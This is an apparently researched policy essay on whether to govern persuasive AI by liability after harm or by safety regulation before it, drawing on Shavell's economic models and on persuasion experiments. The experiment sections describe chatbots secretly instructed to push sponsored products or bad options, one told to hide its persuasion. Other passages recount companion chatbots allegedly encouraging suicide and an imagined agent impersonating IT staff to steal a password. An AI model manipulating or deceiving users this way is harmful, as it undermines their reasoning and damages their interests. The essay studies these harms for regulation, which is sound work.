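# Governing persuasive AI before or after harm: liability, safety regulation and capability evaluations

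## Persuasion, manipulation and the two kinds of legal rule

Persuasive AI systems are programs, now mostly built on large language models, whose conversation can change what people believe or do. Many users welcome this and ask chatbots to coach them through a diet, a course or a new skill. The same ability can also lead people to hurt themselves, waste money or let an intruder into their employer's network. Lawmakers who want to limit such harm must decide whether to wait until a system has caused it and then make someone pay, or to act earlier, based on what the system is able to do.

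This question already matters because, in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, AI systems shifted people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Most of the effect had faded some months later, and the experiments tested only text, not speech.

### Liability and safety regulation

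Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and usually the victim enforces it by suing. If an object falls from a crane and injures a passer-by, the passer-by can claim damages from the construction firm. If the crew works carelessly but harms no one, there is nothing to claim. Safety regulation consists of requirements that a business must meet before or during an activity, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A restaurant may not open until it has passed its safety inspection, even if its kitchen would never have made anyone ill. Both examples come from Shavell (2003), *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*.

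Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, and ex post rules apply after it. A rule's trigger is the fact that someone must establish before a legal duty or sanction applies. Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, is in Shavell's words "triggered only by the occurrence of harm". For the restaurant, the trigger is the missing inspection.

The state can act ex ante in two ways. It can prevent an act altogether, as when it refuses a nuclear power plant permission to operate. It can also leave people free to act and punish them for the act itself, as when it fines a hotel for running without sprinklers although no fire has broken out. Applied to AI, prevention would keep a model off the market until it had passed a test. Under a sprinkler-type rule, the developer could release the model freely but would pay a fine if the required safeguards were missing.

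The two kinds of rule also differ in who starts the legal process. An injured person brings a liability claim, while public inspectors enforce safety regulation. An injunction mixes the two, since a private person can ask a court to stop something dangerous, such as a neighbour keeping ferocious dogs, before it causes harm.

A ban may also bind a firm from the first day of sale and still be triggered only by harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study published in March, point out that the European Union's ban on manipulative AI covers only practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That makes it a harm-based rule, which applies only once harm has occurred or someone can show that it is likely. A capability-based rule would instead be triggered by what a model can do when instructed, whether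 or not it does so in ordinary use.

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue and what each system costs to run. He adds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that liability is less effective where harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly across many people. Persuasion can cause both kinds of harm.

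### Four cases

- A companion chatbot, which people use as a friend or confidant, talks for weeks with a lonely user in distress. The user harms himself, and his family believes that the chatbot encouraged him.
- A shopping assistant steers buyers towards a blender that is worse than its rival, because the company running the assistant earns a commission on it. Each buyer loses a little money, and hardly any of them find out.
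- Shortly before an election, a campaign sets an AI system to exchange text messages with millions of voters and argue with each of them individually. Some change their minds, and none of them can point to a loss of their own.
- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, poses as a colleague from the IT department and talks an employee into giving up her password. Intruders then copy the records of the firm's customers.

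Claims about companion chatbots have reached the courts. On 11 June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the United States, alleging that the chatbot encouraged her daughter to take her own life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against the company in San Francisco, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. These are allegations, but a similar case was reported before these lawsuits. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly urged him on.

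Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the shopping case. They gave a model a hidden instruction to favour one of two invented food supplements and let it talk to people who were choosing between them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The password case is hypothetical, though human fraudsters have long used the same trick by telephone.

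### What counts as manipulation

A law against manipulative AI needs to define manipulation, and everyday usage is little help because people apply the word to anything from flattery to fraud. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a set of definitions in 2024, and Google DeepMind based its 2026 tests on those definitions.

Persuasion is the broad term for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, as long as the person could at least in theory resist. Coercion doesn't allow resistance, because it works through threats or through incentives too strong to refuse. Coercion is also open, since the victim of a threat knows what is happening, whereas manipulation tends to be covert.

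El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Both are likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI output is manipulative if it instead exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to undermine the person's own decision-making. Manipulation can bypass reason by working below the level of awareness, or it can stir up a fear or desire that the person notices and follows against her better judgement.

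Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, such as the belief in an IT colleague who does not exist. A companion chatbot that plays on a user's guilt whenever he tries to log off may be manipulating him without saying anything false. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, blurs this distinction by describing the danger as AI altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". A law that used this phrase would not cover a chatbot that manipulates without deceiving.

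Intent is a harder issue. Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional, but the 2024 definition of a manipulative output refers only to the output's likely effects. Akbulut and colleagues include intent, describing manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The difference may be slight in a research paper, but it could decide a court case, because someone would have to establish whose intent was involved and then prove it. The company behind the shopping assistant chose to take the commission, whereas the developer of the companion may have only wanted to make an agreeable product.

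There is also no firm line between manipulation and nudging, which means rearranging a choice without removing any option. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, while El-Sayed and colleagues list default options and decoy offers among the mechanisms of AI persuasion that call for safeguards. A shopping assistant that adds the worse of two blenders to the basket unless the buyer objects falls somewhere between nudging and manipulation.

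El-Sayed and colleagues concede that even the main distinction, between rational persuasion and manipulation, is hard to sustain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. They also count technical language that the listener cannot follow as manipulation in disguise, so a sound argument can still fail as rational persuasion. The same difficulty arises in the election case. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage of AI largely to the number of factual claims it makes in a conversation, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. A conversation full of accurate claims looks like rational persuasion, at least while the voter can keep up with it. If enough of the claims are false, it begins to meet the definition of manipulation, even if its tone stays the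 same.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can do two kinds of harm. Process harm is the injury to a person's autonomy when manipulation bypasses or overrides her reasoning, even if nothing else follows. Outcome harm is the damage that results from what she then believes or does. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, but that it does outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's own interests.

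Rational persuasion does no process harm on this account, but it can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and so triggers an eating disorder. Process harm also doesn't settle whether manipulation is wrong overall. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, which means it counts against an act but can be outweighed by stronger reasons, as perhaps when a nurse flatters a frightened patient into taking his medicine.

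A rule has to target one of these harms or the other because the same conduct can cause one without the other. Suppose the shopping assistant falsely says that only two blenders are left, and the buyer loves the one she buys. The lie would violate a rule against process harm, but under a rule against outcome harm there would be nothing to compensate. In the companion case, the injury is clear but the process harm may not be. The transcript may show only that the chatbot agreed with everything its user said, and whether such agreement is a manipulative technique is debatable.

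Nobody can call a changed vote a bad decision without taking sides in the election, so a rule about outcomes is hard to apply to the persuasion of voters. A rule about process is easier to apply, because it depends on whether the system lied or played on fear. The password case raises the question of whose loss counts. The employee's reasoning has suffered, but most of the damage falls on her employer and its customers. Under a strict reading of the self-interest test of Akbulut and colleagues, there might be no outcome harm in that case. El-Sayed and colleagues do count harm to others, such as violence that a manipulated person commits. A statute aimed at outcomes would have to specify which losses count.

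El-Sayed and colleagues argue for paying more attention to process, which they say technology companies have neglected. In their view, people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is bad. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Developers can also work on a model's techniques directly, whereas outcomes have many causes outside their control. And since manipulation leaves people less able to choose well, curbing it should also prevent many bad outcomes.

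The case is good but has two weak points. First, agreeing that manipulation is wrong is of little help to a regulator if, as the same researchers admit, manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasion in an actual conversation. Second, the hope of preventing bad outcomes rests on the empirical assumption that the techniques that look manipulative are the ones that change what people do. A process rule would also produce some odd results, because it would cover petty emotional pressure that fooled nobody but not honest advice that put someone in hospital.

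Whether a rule targets outcomes or process is tied to whether it applies before or after harm. A lawsuit for damages requires a loss, so liability tends to focus on outcomes even when the complaint is about how a product works. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death, which is the loss the suit depends on. Before release there are no real-world outcomes to examine. Akbulut and colleagues note that testers can reliably observe the model's behaviour at that stage, so safety regulation tends to focus on process. A regulator can also demand evidence about likely outcomes from trials with volunteers, but researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on their subjects, so they measure small changes in belief or behaviour and infer larger effects from them.

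Sylvie Delacroix, of King's College London, thinks that both targets miss something. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026), she argues that chatbots that remember their users and answer each one according to a stored profile gradually narrow what a person is able to notice as important. This can happen without changing any of the person's beliefs, and she may be content with, even proud of, who she has become. Delacroix regards this as harm to a capacity, and thinks that accounts of bypassed reasoning cannot explain it. Her argument applies worryingly well to companion chatbots. But it is conceptual, and it gives lawmakers no obvious event to trigger a legal response, because a contented user has no reason to complain and, by Delacroix's own account, the measures used in persuasion trials would not detect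 the change.

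## How the economic theory chooses between liability and safety regulation

Economists who study accidents put a money value on harm and look for the legal rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions. They leave aside what makes a harm wrongful, so process harm counts only if someone puts a price on it. Outcome harm fits this method better, and the theory gives fairly exact conditions under which lawsuits after such harm are preferable to safety requirements before it.

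### The four determinants

The four factors that Shavell identified do not all point the same way.

People usually know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which favours liability. A man who fells a tree in his back yard can see how near it stands to his neighbour's garage, and no agency could write a rule for that one tree. If he has to pay for a crushed garage, he has a reason to use what he knows. Regulation does better where everyone knows the danger, as with speeding past a school, or where judging it takes expertise that private parties lack. Shavell thinks such a lack of expertise is at least plausible for many environmental and health risks, since judging them may take medical or ecological training.

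Regulation can be the better choice when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. A company that owns $1 million can lose no more than $1 million whether its dam floods a field or a town, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to protect the town. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, even if it is large and financially healthy. A rule about how to build the dam works regardless of the owner's wealth, provided that inspectors enforce it.

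The chance that whoever caused the harm will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether it came from his workplace, medical X-rays or no identifiable source. Some illnesses appear only long after the exposure, and some losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A victim of manipulation may never learn that it took place.

Liability has lower administrative costs than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with restaurant fires. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and lower the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth buying. A regulator who visits every restaurant to check for them spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, which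 makes injurers pay only if they took too little care, a court makes the same $500 check only after a fire. Owners who expect to pay for fires will install the sprinklers, so the court's expected cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would narrow the gap but not close it, because sprinklers reduce the number of fires a court must investigate without reducing the number of inspections needed.

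That comparison assumes a court can check the sprinklers as cheaply and accurately as an inspector can, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives. He also does not conclude from the restaurant example that liability should replace regulation, because some injurers still cannot pay and some causes are hard to prove.

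### Shavell's model

Shavell's formal model covers everything except administrative cost. A firm spends x dollars on care. For the maker of a companion chatbot, care might mean testing it in simulated conversations with people in distress. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the firm spends more, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm h, which differs from firm to firm. Society wants the lowest total of spending and expected harm:

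x + p(x)h

At the best level of care, one more dollar spent on care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that could do more harm should therefore spend more.

Liability gives the firm a different sum to minimise. Let y be the firm's assets and q the chance that a harm leads to a successful claim. (Shavell defines q as the chance of a suit, but in his model every suit succeeds.) Under strict liability, which makes the injurer pay however careful it was, the firm chooses x to minimise

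x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Take a firm that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and has an even chance of escaping suit. It will take only as much care as if the harm were $30,000. A negligence rule changes the equations slightly but leaves the general results intact.

The regulator, by contrast, knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm any particular firm could do, so it must set one standard of care for all firms. Shavell derives five propositions from these assumptions.

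1. Under liability alone, firms take the right amount of care only if suit is certain and they can pay for the whole harm. Otherwise they take too little. More dangerous firms still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.
2. Under regulation alone, the best standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.
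3. Regulation is better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if firms differ little in the harm they could do. Otherwise liability is better.
4. If both apply, and q and y are only moderately low, the best standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone, and the more dangerous firms exceed it for fear of lawsuits. If q or y is very low, the best standard is the same as under regulation alone and no firm exceeds it.
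5. Regulation alone is therefore enough when q or y is very low. Liability alone is best when suit is certain and firms can pay in full. Between these extremes, the two together are best.

In the fourth proposition, the regulatory standard is lower when firms also face liability than when a regulator works alone. Lowering the standard under regulation alone makes every firm less careful, but when firms are also liable, only the safer ones respond, and they were spending too much on precautions anyway. The dangerous firms keep spending because they could lose a lawsuit.

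In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't, and liability cannot make firms respond to what they don't know. In Shavell's illustration, an accident does an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm at every firm in the industry, and only the regulator knows which figure is right. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard to set alongside liability is zero, $70 or $81 of care, respectively. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot simply tell firms what it knows, because some information is too technical to pass on. That assumption seems less likely to hold for AI developers, who employ their own experts and may know more about their models than any agency does, at least until the agency can test those models itself.

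### A numerical example

Shavell illustrates the basic model with firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, in $1,000 steps, with each amount equally likely. If a firm spends x dollars on care, its chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(-0.1x), so each extra $10 cuts the chance by about 63%. The right amount of care for a firm whose accident would cause h dollars of harm is 10·ln(0.1h), which runs from about $69 for the least harmful accidents to $92 for the most harmful. A regulator who must set the same requirement for every firm should require $86.12, the right amount for the average harm of $55,000.

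Shavell compares this standard with liability for three combinations of a firm's assets and its chance of being sued. The table adds the average total cost per firm, calculated from his formulas and rounded to ten cents.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Cost under liability alone | Cost under regulation alone | Better alone, according to Shavell | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
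| $80,000 | 90% | $94.70 | $96.10 | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.20 | $96.10 | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.40 | $96.10 | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the middle row, the calculated cost is about five cents lower under regulation, so that case is better read as a tie. The other two rows agree with Shavell. A $70 standard changes what firms do only if they could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and a $76 standard raises that figure to about $31,000. In the last row, the standard binds every firm and liability adds nothing.

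In this example, combining liability and safety regulation saves less than ten cents per firm in every row, compared with using the better of the two alone. The example supports Shavell's reasoning about when to combine them, but gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

### What happens when q is very small

The lowest chance of suit Shavell considers is 50%, which is high for harms that victims may not notice. The same formula can show what happens at 1%. A firm that could do $55,000 of harm and has ample assets spends about $86 on care if it is certain to be sued (q = 1), and the chance of an accident is then 1 in 5,500. Expected harm is $10, so the total cost to society is about $96.

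If q is 0.01, the firm acts as though the harm were only $550. It spends about $40 on care, and the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 55. Expected harm is now $1,000 and the total cost about $1,040, nearly eleven times the earlier $96. The firm is better off, since it pays $40 for care and expects to pay $10 in damages. A standard requiring $86 of care would bring the total back to $96 whatever the value of q.

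These figures depend heavily on the formula, which assumes that a few dollars of care greatly improve safety. They aren't estimates for AI, and if precautions against manipulation are less effective than the formula assumes, carelessness adds less harm. The direction of the effect still applies to AI, and a firm with plenty of money can still be careless if it rarely faces a claim.

One remedy is to raise damages to h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability that it leads to a successful claim. Shavell explains that this restores the right incentive. If q is 0.01, the $55,000 harm in the example calls for damages of $5.5 million. The court must be able to estimate q, and the firm must own $5.5 million. A firm with assets of y will take the right amount of care only for harms up to q times y, so a low q can make even a rich company judgment-proof. With q at 0.01, a company worth $1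 billion has no more reason to prevent a $100 million harm than a $10 million one.

### Uncertain standards and unequal wealth

In Shavell's model, liability fails because firms escape suit or run out of money. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen 1987; final version 1990) argues that it can fail even when neither happens. In this paper's model, firms face a negligence rule but don't know how much care a court will demand. Each firm minimises the sum of its spending on care and its expected liability, which is the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court will find its care inadequate.

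Extra care benefits such a firm twice, by making accidents less costly and by making a finding of negligence less likely. If the firm knows almost exactly how much care the court will require, taking slightly more removes nearly all of its liability, so it takes more care than society needs. If the firm has little idea what the court will require, a little more care hardly changes its chance of being found negligent. It may also escape liability without that care, so it takes too little. Kolstad and his co-authors give car accidents as an example of a well-understood standard and genetic engineering, then new, as an example of an uncertain one. Companion chatbots are probably closer to genetic engineering, since the first lawsuits over them are recent and developers have few judgments to show them what courts expect.

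A minimum standard helps where firms would otherwise take too little care and does damage where they would take too much. Where it helps, Kolstad and colleagues would set it below the socially best level, because firms unsure how a court would rule will then take more care than the minimum. But if no suit over a harm can succeed, the regulator should require the full amount of care, since nothing else will produce it. They mention that this might happen when a harm is so new that nobody knows whom it affects or how badly, or when it has many victims who each lose too little to recognise the loss. The shopping assistant with its inferior blenders closely fits the second case.

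Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment with the same main title, pointed out a flaw in the mathematics, which calculated the firm's expected payment from the average harm over all accidents. A negligent firm pays only when the court finds against it, and the harm in those cases may differ from the average. The result still holds if courts award the harm expected beforehand instead of the actual harm, and if the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the circumstances that shape the court's view. Ewerhart and Schmitz consider these added assumptions mild, though the first differs from ordinary damages, which compensate a victim for her actual loss.

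Schmitz (2000) objects in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that the model of Kolstad and his co-authors cannot explain why anyone would want liability as well as regulation, because in that model a regulator working alone could bring about the ideal level of care. Shavell's case for combining the two has a different weakness in assuming that courts keep awarding too little and never raise damages to make up for injurers who escape liability.

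Suppose that courts do correct for this and award h/q. Schmitz shows that combining liability with regulation then never helps if all firms are equally wealthy. Regulation alone is best below a certain level of wealth, and liability alone is best above it. Combining them can help if firms differ in wealth and enough of them are poor. The standard then keeps the poor firms careful, while the threat of damages makes rich and dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than under regulation alone. Applying the standard only to poor firms and leaving rich ones to the courts would work better still, but Schmitz notes that this might violate the principle of equal treatment.

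Schmitz's argument for a combined system looks like the stronger of the two for AI. It doesn't depend on courts repeating a mistake forever, and it fits an industry that contains some of the richest companies in the world alongside very small ones. But his correction assumes that courts can multiply damages by as much as they need to. If q is one in a hundred or less, few judges are likely to multiply them by enough, and Shavell's original assumption becomes realistic again.

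### Regulation as a source of information

All of these models describe what regulation requires of firms, while *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) examines what firms can learn from it. Suppose a company has a safe design for a nuclear power plant. It knows that if an accident happens anyway, a court may wrongly conclude that the design was unsafe and award heavy damages. The company may therefore decide not to build the plant, and the public would lose benefits, such as cleaner air, that the company's profits don't reflect.

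A regulator can help by examining the design in advance and limiting the damages that a company with an approved design would face. Even if the regulator is no better informed than the court, its verdict comes at a more useful time, before the company decides whether to build and which precautions to take. But the regulator will also approve some unsafe designs, and the companies that own them will then have less reason to be careful.

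Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour complete immunity for approved firms only where an activity is worth having even without proper precautions. They suggest that vaccines may meet this test but airliner maintenance does not. Where an activity fails the test, approved firms should still pay damages, but lower ones. In their model, regulation adds nothing if courts never mistake safe firms for unsafe ones, or if firms capture the full social benefit of their activity.

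Shavell takes the opposite view on immunity. He argues that a firm that has met every regulatory requirement should still be open to negligence claims, because a court investigating a single accident can examine many more aspects of the firm's conduct than a regulator who must check every firm. For example, a pre-release test of a chatbot might cover flattery and false claims but miss late-night notifications to users who have stopped replying.

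For persuasive AI, this disagreement matters less than another assumption in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, that every accident leads to a lawsuit. That assumption makes protection from lawsuits very valuable. A developer whose users seldom discover that its AI has manipulated them faces little risk of liability, so it would gain little from immunity. Early information could still help that developer, for instance by showing which behaviour needs correcting, but the developer would need some other reason to act on it.

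### Who could pay for harm from persuasive AI

Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether the leading developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the subject. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each could pay damages for the death of a companion chatbot's user many times over. Younger developers such as OpenAI are not in this group, and Trout expects insurance to matter more for smaller firms.

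The $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not a forecast of harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, a harm that no developer could pay for and no plausible insurance policy would cover. Harms from persuasion will mostly be smaller, but they can add up. If an assistant led each of 100 million users to waste $500, the total would be $50 billion. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what the responsible firm can pay. This would give each company a reason to care how its competitors behave, but it would not address harms for which nobody brings a claim.

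Deployers are often less able than developers to pay damages. A start-up can offer a companion chatbot by paying for access to a large developer's model, and it may own little beyond its brand and a few months' cash. If a court orders it to compensate a bereaved family, it can close without paying in full. Shavell lists several responses to the judgment-proof problem, including requiring a minimum level of assets for anyone who wants to carry on the activity, and vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm done by another over whom it has some control. Vicarious liability would let the family claim against the developer. Whether that is sensible depends on how much control the developer has, since it may be able to cut off the start-up's access but may know little about what the chatbot says.

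Insurance is another way to ensure that small firms can pay. It protects the public as well as the victim only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium whether it is careful or not. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) warns that past data will often predict the most important AI risks poorly, because the technology changes fast and nobody collects or discloses the data in a standard form. Trout reports that insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their policies, although he thinks existing policies still cover most of the losses seen so far.

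Trout sees little need for insurers to police frequent, small accidents, partly because customers and competition already push firms to prevent them. That may hold for a program that crashes or gets a sum wrong, but it is less convincing for manipulation, because buyers who don't realise that an assistant has steered them towards a worse blender won't switch to another assistant.

Anonymous operators are the hardest case. The intruder who sets an AI agent to pose as a colleague from the IT department may have money, but the victim can't sue someone she can't identify. Safety regulation aimed at him also fails because a criminal won't comply with it, whereas Shavell's model assumes that every firm obeys the standard. The law can still reach the developer whose model he used, through a claim for damages or a requirement to build in safeguards before release. The choice between liability and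 regulation then has to be made for the developer, who seldom lacks the money to pay damages.

### What it would cost to run each system

Regulation is expensive in the restaurant example because an inspector has to visit every kitchen, whereas a single AI model can talk with millions of people. If a round of tests cost $5 million (an invented figure) and the model had 100 million users, the tests would cost five cents per user. Liability loses much of its advantage in administrative cost when a regulator can examine a product once and learn something about how it will behave with all its users.

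The regulator's savings depend on how many uses one test can cover. A developer may release several versions of a model in a year, each of which might need a new test. Deployers also add their own instructions. In the food supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, a hidden instruction turned a general-purpose model into a biased sales assistant. A regulator who wanted to check every such deployment would have to inspect them one by one, and there are far more deployers than developers. On cost alone, it makes sense to test models centrally and investigate individual deployments only after a complaint or an injury.

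Each lawsuit over persuasion would be expensive. A court dealing with a companion chatbot may have to read months of transcripts and hear experts on psychology and on the model's training. Total legal costs could still be low, but only if few people sue. Lawsuits may be rare because the threat of them prevents harm, as in the restaurant example, where it has made owners install sprinklers. They may also be rare because suing costs more than the harm. Shavell describes such a case, in which an injurer could prevent a harm that is otherwise sure to occur by spending a hundredth of its value, but spends nothing because no victim will sue. Similarly, if a shopping assistant costs each of a million buyers $10, they will probably not sue, even though they lose $10 million in total.

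## Harms that go unnoticed or are spread over many people

In Shavell's model, q is a single number, the chance that a harm leads to a successful claim. For harm from persuasion, that number combines four steps. The victim has to notice that something influenced her to her cost. She has to trace the influence to an AI system and to the company behind it. She has to find a lawsuit worth the trouble, and then she has to prove that the system caused her loss. If each probability below is the chance of passing a step after passing the earlier ones, then

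q = P(notice) × P(trace) × P(sue) × P(prove)

Suppose that one victim in five notices, half of those trace the influence, a tenth of those sue, and three in ten of those win. These figures are invented, and none of them is extreme, but together they give

q = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

Only three harms in a thousand then lead to payment, so a firm has reason to treat a harm of $1,000 as if it were $3. Improving a single step doesn't help much. If every victim noticed the harm, q would rise to 0.015. If instead everyone who traced the harm also sued, q would rise to 0.03.

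### Why successful manipulation is hard to notice

Unlike someone with a broken leg, a person whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief typically does not know that she has been harmed, and she can usually give reasons for the belief. If she later realises where it came from, she may well drop it, so the planted beliefs that people keep are mostly ones they regard as their own.

People can fail to notice the loss as well as the influence. The buyer of the inferior blender has little reason to suspect a loss, because her blender works and she never tried the other one. In the password case, the employee may learn the truth only when the stolen records turn up for sale. Relatives or friends sometimes notice what the victim does not. The families suing OpenAI over suicides knew about the deaths and had every reason to look for an explanation. Nobody would have such a reason if a companion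 chatbot made its user slightly more isolated each month.

User ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a conversation disempowering if it leaves a person less able to form accurate beliefs or act on her own values. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that such cases were rare, but that the affected users at first rated the conversations positively.

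### Experiments on noticing

The most direct evidence comes from a shopping task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books.

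| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

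Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average scores are low mostly because few participants reported bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade them openly, 22.3% did, compared with 14.6% when it hid its aim. Those who reported bias usually named the right books.

The most persuasive chatbot in this experiment had no instruction to hide anything, yet more than three-quarters of the people who used it reported no bias. An instruction to hide the persuasion cut reports of bias by about a third, but it also cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page by more than half. This matters for liability because Shavell's model treats q as fixed, while a company that writes its assistant's instructions can affect it. The company can reduce its expected damages by making manipulation less harmful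 or by making it harder to notice. The loss of persuasiveness makes the second option unattractive here, but a company that feared lawsuits more than it valued sales might still choose it.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book, and repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. In the three groups that talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, so learning about the influence doesn't necessarily lead a buyer to make a claim. But the experiment measured influence and awareness, not harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and participants had little to complain about.

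*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people were given imaginary problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a friend. Each problem had one good solution and three bad ones. Participants discussed it with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of promoting a bad option, or an assistant with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

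In the financial problems, participants moved to a bad option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden aim, 59.6% with the added tactics and 28.3% with the neutral assistant. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant in the financial problems, which would make the effect there smaller.

This study measured influence but did not ask participants whether they thought the assistant had a hidden motive. Some raised the suspicion unprompted. Among those who discussed financial problems, 13.2% did so when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also used tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Others may have been suspicious without saying so, and each percentage comes from only about forty people. If the financial result holds up, the tactics attracted suspicion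 without leading to more bad choices, and lawsuits would be more likely to catch an assistant that uses them than an equally harmful one that has only a hidden aim.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment on 14 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard overstated the result in its report on the study, *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users into making bad decisions*, which said people chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often. Nonalgorithmic explains that the odds rose by this factor. In the 2025 version of the paper, the rate of harmful switches roughly doubled in the financial problems and tripled in the emotional ones.

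Expertise may not help people much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial with 50 professional analysts. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives more detail. The analysts spent about an hour working with an AI coding agent to decide whether an invented farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. The work involved four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position.

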